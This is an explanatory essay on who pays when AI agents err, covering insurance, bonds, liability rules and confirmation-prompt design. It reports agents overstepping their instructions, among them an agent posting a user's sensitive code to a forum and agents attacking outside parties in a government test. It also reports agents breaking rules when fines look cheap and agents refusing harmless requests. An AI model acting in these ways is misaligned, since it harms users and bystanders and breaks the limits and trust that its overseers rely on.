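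A duty to insure is hard to enforce when operators can't be identified. Cars can be traced by their license plates and reactors by their addresses, but the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh never gave a name. The duty would be easier to enforce on commercial providers, such as those that must already register with Visa, than on people who run free software at home. It also depends on insurers being willing to offer cover. If they exclude AI while the law requires insurance, the requirement would in effect ban agents. A rule modeled on car insurance would cover harm to others, so it would not compensate the user who got the wrong boots.

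A provider can get a surety bond for a particular agent. If the agent causes a loss, the bonding company pays the victim and then recovers the money from the provider, so the provider still has a reason to prevent mistakes. The provider could instead deposit cash in escrow with a neutral third party. Software could release the deposit when signed records show that the agent exceeded its spending limit, but disputes over ambiguous instructions would still need an arbitrator.

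Requiring a $500 deposit for each of the more than 10 million Muse agents would tie up at least $5 billion, and $500 would cover little of a defamed roofer's loss. A deposit equal to the agent's spending limit would make more sense. An agent allowed to spend $120 on shoes would need a $120 deposit, held only until the return period ended.

A compensation fund spreads the cost more cheaply, because few agents cause a loss at any one time. Shipowners have insured one another in this way for about 170 years, through mutual clubs that now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Providers and business users of agents could form similar clubs. If 0.05% of $200 purchases went wrong and the fund refunded those in full, it would need 10 cents per purchase, plus running costs. But careful providers would subsidize careless ones unless the fee rose with each provider's record of mistakes.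 The fund would also attract false claims from people who merely regretted a purchase.

Larger funds could cover the losses from the faulty update. The AIUC report suggests layers modeled on American nuclear law. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would back both. The report warns against copying the federal program for terrorism losses, which it says works as a subsidy and weakens the incentive to prevent losses. Such a fund would help insurers survive a catastrophe, but it wouldn't help with the claims of people like Geoffrey Fowler unless their own insurers or providers paid first.

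### Do insurers make agents safer?

Supporters of insurance hope that it will make agents safer as well as pay claims. CSIS argues that insurers have long acted as private regulators. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes shape American building law, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. Insurers could have a similar effect on AI agents by charging less to cover safer ones. AIUC already ties its terms to audits, and the insurer Beazley asks about a customer's AI governance before offering coverage.

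Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarizes, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on customers' security. Insurers set shallow security requirements, enforced them unevenly, and did little to reduce the risk they covered. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, they arguably financed the criminals whose attacks they insured against.

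Cyber insurance seems a better guide to insuring AI agents than fire insurance, because cyber insurers also have trouble seeing what a customer's software is doing. As in cyber insurance, insurers are already competing to make coverage easy to buy. Testudo, a newer company that insures businesses using other companies' generative AI, promised brokers a policy without invasive, time-consuming audits. This suits a small firm that couldn't audit its supplier's model anyway, but it gives the firm little reason to use agents more carefully.

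CSIS accepts the criticism and says AI insurers could do better with shared incident data and independent inspections. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardized incident reports. These would help insurers estimate how often an update goes wrong, a rate that was only assumed in the refund calculation.

The case for licensed inspectors needs more caution. The idea comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS research. Connecticut will start a voluntary pilot in July 2027, in which passing an inspection counts as evidence in a lawsuit. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a company isn't liable for the types of harm the inspectors checked for. Victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, deceived the inspectors or hid serious risks. If an inspection covered false statements,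 the roofer could lose his case against a company that had only been careless.

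## How do rules on redress change the behaviour of agents and their providers?

Insurers can offer a careful provider a lower premium, but a provider that expects to pay nothing for its agents' mistakes has little reason to buy insurance. The rules on who pays therefore affect how hard companies try to prevent mistakes.

Economists who study accident law usually want a loss to fall on the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent it with the least expense or effort. Geoffrey Fowler could have prevented the $31.43 egg order by watching his screen constantly, but then the agent would have saved him little effort. Instacart could have asked every customer to confirm twice, which would have annoyed the many who weren't using agents. OpenAI could have made Operator's confirmation step more reliable for all its users at once, so it was probably the least-cost avoider. For other mistakes,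 the least-cost avoider is the user. If someone who wears size 10 asks for size 9, nobody else can easily catch the error.

Often several parties could help prevent the harm an agent causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the legal economist Steven Shavell's work, warns that a party with no exposure to the loss will invest too little in preventing it. For agents, the law often fails to expose the right parties. It can hold the person who approves the agent's last step liable, but not the designer of the memory system that caused the error.

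### When is a confirmation prompt worth adding?

Suppose a provider's agents make 1,000 purchases, get 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs someone $40.

1,000 × 0.01 × $40 = $400

A prompt that asks the user to approve each order would prevent 80% of this loss, or $320. But it would annoy some users, who would then use the agent less, and this would cost the provider $100. The prompt is worth having because it saves $220 more than it costs. But the provider compares the $100 with only its own share of the $320.

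$100 ÷ $320 = 31.25%

If the provider bears less than about 31% of the losses, it makes more money without the prompt.

| Share of losses the provider bears | What the prompt saves the provider | Provider's gain or loss from adding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$100 |
| 25% | $80 | −$20 |
| 50% | $160 | +$60 |
| 100% | $320 | +$220 |

Under the payment rules, the agent's provider often bears none of the loss. American Express's promise to protect cardholders from agents' errors helps users, but it moves the loss to American Express, which can't add a confirmation prompt to another company's app.

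A right to sue the provider might not change much, because few people would sue over $40. If the provider were fully liable but only a quarter of users claimed, it would pay 25% of the losses and still leave out the prompt. An automatic refund charged to the provider would be more effective.

Providers also care about their reputations. The prompt prevents eight mistakes for $100, so it pays for itself if each mistake would have cost the provider $12.50 in lost business. OpenAI tightened Operator's confirmations after Fowler's complaint, although no court had ordered it to. This pressure is weaker when the victim isn't a customer, like the roofer whom a rival's agent accused of fraud, because the victim has no subscription to cancel.

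A liable provider may raise its prices instead of making its agent safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other firms access to its AI, and in one case making that company liable raises its fees but leaves its investment in safety unchanged. This outcome seems less likely when the customers are consumers, who rarely know an agent's error rate and so can't easily choose a safer one. Higher prices can also be a good deal for customers. In the example, a fully liable provider that added the prompt would face costs of $100 for lost use and $80 for the remaining mistakes, or 18 cents per purchase, compared with 40 cents per purchase for mistakes without the prompt.

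### Negligence or strict liability?

Under a negligence rule, the provider pays only if it was careless. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would have prevented, so leaving out a $100 prompt that prevents $320 of losses would be careless. Once the provider adds the prompt, it owes nothing for the $80 of losses that the prompt doesn't prevent. Under strict liability, it pays for those losses as well.

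In theory, both rules lead the provider to add the prompt. Their effects differ when a court can't easily assess the precaution. A judge can easily tell that a confirmation screen is missing, but not whether a company should have trained its model for another week. Suppose another $30 of testing would prevent half of the remaining $80 loss. A strictly liable provider would do the testing, because it would avoid $40 in liability. Under negligence, the provider would do it only if it expected a court to discover the omission and call it careless.

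Unlike negligence, strict liability also makes the provider take into account the harm from every extra purchase it encourages, even a carefully made one. Shavell explained this difference in 1980, and *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) credits that work with establishing the main results on the two rules.

Users who never bear a loss have less reason to be careful, so a strict rule needs an exception for the user's own fault. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests making the provider responsible when an agent acts outside its permitted scope, fails to keep the required logs or ignores a withdrawal of permission. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions and for "knowingly overriding required warnings". The word "knowingly" matters because the exception should not cover someone who clicked "yes" out of habit.

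Courts should be careful about making liability depend on how closely a person controlled the agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then escape liability by failing to control their programs. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had told it to respond to people without asking. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

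### Defendants who can't pay

None of this works on a judgment-proof defendant, one that can't pay the damages it owes. Suppose a startup with $100,000 in assets sells an agent that manages other firms' databases. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will destroy $1 million worth of data, an expected loss of $10,000. A backup system would prevent this for $4,000. But the startup can lose at most $100,000, so its expected liability is only $1,000, and the backups look to it like a waste of money.

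A liability cap in the provider's terms can weaken a rich company's incentive to prevent harm, just as a lack of assets can weaken a startup's. If a hijacked agent sends $900 to a fake shop and the cap is $100, the provider bears at most a ninth of the loss. Compulsory insurance, bonds or deposits can restore some of the incentive. A regulator could also require backups, whatever the startup's assets.

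Kolt is also concerned that large companies might sell only general agents if courts expected more care from specialized ones, such as those built for legal work. Smaller companies, with less money for testing or damages, would then build the specialized agents.

### What safer designs cost

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks before OpenAI added safeguards. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Confirmation prompts cut the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. Two weeks after the release, it failed to ask before buying Fowler's eggs.

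The prompt also has to get the user's attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another left the review to an AI model, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

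The people with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. About 60% of the unrequested actions this group faced went through, and users had personally approved 133 of those 148. The group asked to approve every action still let about 40% through. People may be more careful with their own money than in a simulation, but users clearly don't catch every mistake that a prompt shows them.

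If the prompt in the earlier example stopped only 60% of the losses, it would save $240, and the provider would add it only if it had to bear at least about 42% of losses. A rule that excuses the provider whenever the user clicked "yes" rewards providers for showing a prompt even if nobody reads it. Courts should ask whether the prompt made the mistake easy to notice.

Agents can also be too cautious. In one standard test, Operator wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for the ordinary GPT-4o model. OpenAI later reported that a newer version had reduced wrongful refusals in agent tasks from 30% to 13%. Liability can encourage this caution, because providers pay for an agent's bad purchases but bear only part of the loss when it fails to make a good one.

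| Design | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap set by the bank or wallet | Limits the loss, even if a criminal hijacks the agent | It blocks some purchases the user wants and misses a wrong item under the cap |
| Delayed purchase | Gives the user time to cancel | The item may sell out or its price may rise |
| Preference for refundable goods | Makes a mistake cheaper to undo | Refundable goods often cost more, and returning them takes time |
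| Agent identity | Lets shops apply special rules and helps victims find who is responsible | It reduces privacy and makes it easier for shops to block agents |

A one-hour delay would have let Fowler cancel the eggs when his card app alerted him. It also requires less of the user than a prompt, because the user has to act only when something is wrong, though it suits groceries better than concert tickets.

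Requiring providers to compensate users for an agent's mistakes can lead agents to buy refundable goods even when they aren't worth the extra money. Suppose a hotel room costs $200, or $220 with free cancellation. If the agent books the wrong night, the user loses the $200 paid for the cheaper room. The extra $20 is worth paying only if the chance of a mistake is above roughly 10%, so an agent with a 1% error rate should usually choose the cheaper room and pay for free cancellation when the user's request was unclear. But a provider that had to cover the loss would prefer the refundable room every time, because the user pays the extra $20.

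Signed mandates can enforce limits on price and product, but somebody still has to choose sensible ones.

### How often do agents exceed their instructions?

The best evidence comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 test tasks. They ran four models on each task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

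Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The researchers started from known failures and deliberately left the forbidden action possible, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of how often real errands go wrong.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This is consistent with the case for prompting users, though agents may also ask in different kinds of tasks. Agents overstepped at similar rates when the action caused direct harm (17.9%) and when it did not (20.8%). Damages are mostly unavailable in the harmless cases, such as when an agent deletes a few promotional emails without permission. Providers should still treat these cases as warnings, since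 the same agent might delete something important next time.

Agents overstep much less when told clearly what they may do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested programming agents on harmless tasks. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, Anthropic's Claude Code never went beyond the task. Without that statement, it went beyond the task in 17.1% of the paired scenarios. Ordinary users seldom write such statements, so a provider could reduce mistakes by having its software draft one for the user to check.

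Agents also seem to err more often by asking too little than by asking too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures from the user's point of view, counts 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which it asked needlessly. Needless questions may be underreported, since they rarely cost anyone money.

The most serious recent evidence concerns harm to outsiders. In July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so they faced far fewer restrictions than they would in a shopping app. Pinsent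 Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances involving two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst instance, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a free software project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

### Does it help to tell an agent who will pay?

If a sentence about liability made agents more careful, providers could easily add one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, tested whether such a sentence works, using simulated dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. Each agent could either finish its task by breaking an ethical rule or choose an option that followed the rule.

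| What the agent heard | Runs that ended in a violation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 70.3% |
| The agent is responsible | 57.6% |
| The user is responsible | 76.9% |

The violation rates are high partly because the researchers designed the scenarios to put the agents under pressure. The effect of the statements about responsibility is still awkward for providers. Telling an agent that it is responsible reduces violations, but this is false, since nobody can collect damages from software. Telling it that the user is responsible seems to increase violations, but is closer to the truth because providers' terms often make the user responsible.

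Mentioning a penalty can also backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to buy toner. An environmental rule required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten models always obeyed. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34%, though five models still complied every time. Gemini returned to 100% when the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

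Economic theory predicts roughly this result for a buyer who treats the fine as a price. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, and the fine was the same amount and would probably never be imposed. Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, but a drop of 66 points is too large to be chance. Under a more neutrally worded rule, news that another company had been fined had the opposite effect, raising compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92%.

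What an agent is told about the harm also affects its behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' dilemmas, the violation rate rose from 70.3% to 88.2% when the stakes fell from life-threatening harm or major losses to minor fines. Most wrong purchases are small, so warning an agent about the harm they cause may do little to prevent them.

The other party to a deal can also influence an agent. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) reports that a counterparty's framing of a situation increased an agent's collusion during a long assignment, mainly through the accumulated conversation. Hours of messages from a seller may therefore weaken the effect of a provider's statement about responsibility.

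### Can liability deter software?

Kolt argues that the three usual ways of controlling human agents work poorly on AI agents.

Incentives work only if the agent wants something for itself. A bonus or a fine won't change the behaviour of software that doesn't value money, and giving the software a financial interest would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that the problem is often competence rather than motivation. For example, the threat of a fine won't correct an agent's misunderstanding of an airline's refund policy.

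Monitoring is difficult because agents act quickly and in large numbers, and because people often use them for work they can't easily check. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. Enforcement is also difficult, since switching an agent off can be expensive if a business depends on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a penalty reaches the responsible person after the event, when the agent may already be repeating the mistake elsewhere.

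*How to Count AIs* (2026) disagrees, arguing that legal penalties can influence an agent if they affect its goals and it learns about them while working. An agent that runs an online shop would have reason to avoid a lawsuit that could freeze the shop's account, even if its developers never trained it to care about the law. The toner experiment partly supports this, since several models responded to the size of the fine, but some of them broke the rule when the fine was small. The argument is also weak for an agent that buys one pair of boots, because it has no account or continuing business for a court to threaten.

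The stronger reply is that liability only needs to deter the companies that train and sell the software, which have money and reputations to lose. Kolt accepts much of this, and wants liability to make developers, deployers and users more cautious. A company can also correct a mistake once and send the correction to every copy of an agent, which no employer can do with people. But several companies may share responsibility for one agent, and each can blame the others. Identifiers and logs are therefore important, and Kolt recommends both.

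Rules on who can claim also affect how providers train their agents. If only users could recover their losses, providers would have a strong reason to train agents to serve users but only a weak reason to train them to protect anyone else. An agent trained this way might, for example, lie to a shop to get its user a student discount.

### Agents that follow the law

One proposal would train agents to refuse illegal acts even when the user would benefit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains the reasoning, which comes from O'Keefe and colleagues. Agency law developed on the assumption that human agents must obey the law themselves, so an employee can't excuse a fraud by saying the boss ordered it. If software has no such duty, a company could profit from illegal acts that a human employee might have refused.

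Okamoto and colleagues tested a much simpler version by instructing the purchasing assistants to follow all laws "regardless of user request". The instruction helped every model, but by very different amounts. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, and the rule was neutrally worded with a small fine, only Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 returned to full compliance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS reached 45%, and DeepSeek's model stayed at 0%. Training might work better than an instruction, but urgent requests like this are common.

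The proposal also needs a definition of what it means for software to follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on a person's intention, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI system. Some conduct is harmless when one person does it but harmful when a very large number of agents do it at once, and laws written for people may not forbid it.

Training agents to follow the law would help bystanders most. An agent trained this way should refuse to attack a stranger's software project and might check court records before accusing a roofer of fraud. The training would do less for users, because buying a user the wrong boots isn't illegal. To prevent that kind of mistake, providers would have to train agents to stay within their instructions, and they have more reason to do so if they pay for the losses when an agent goes beyond them.
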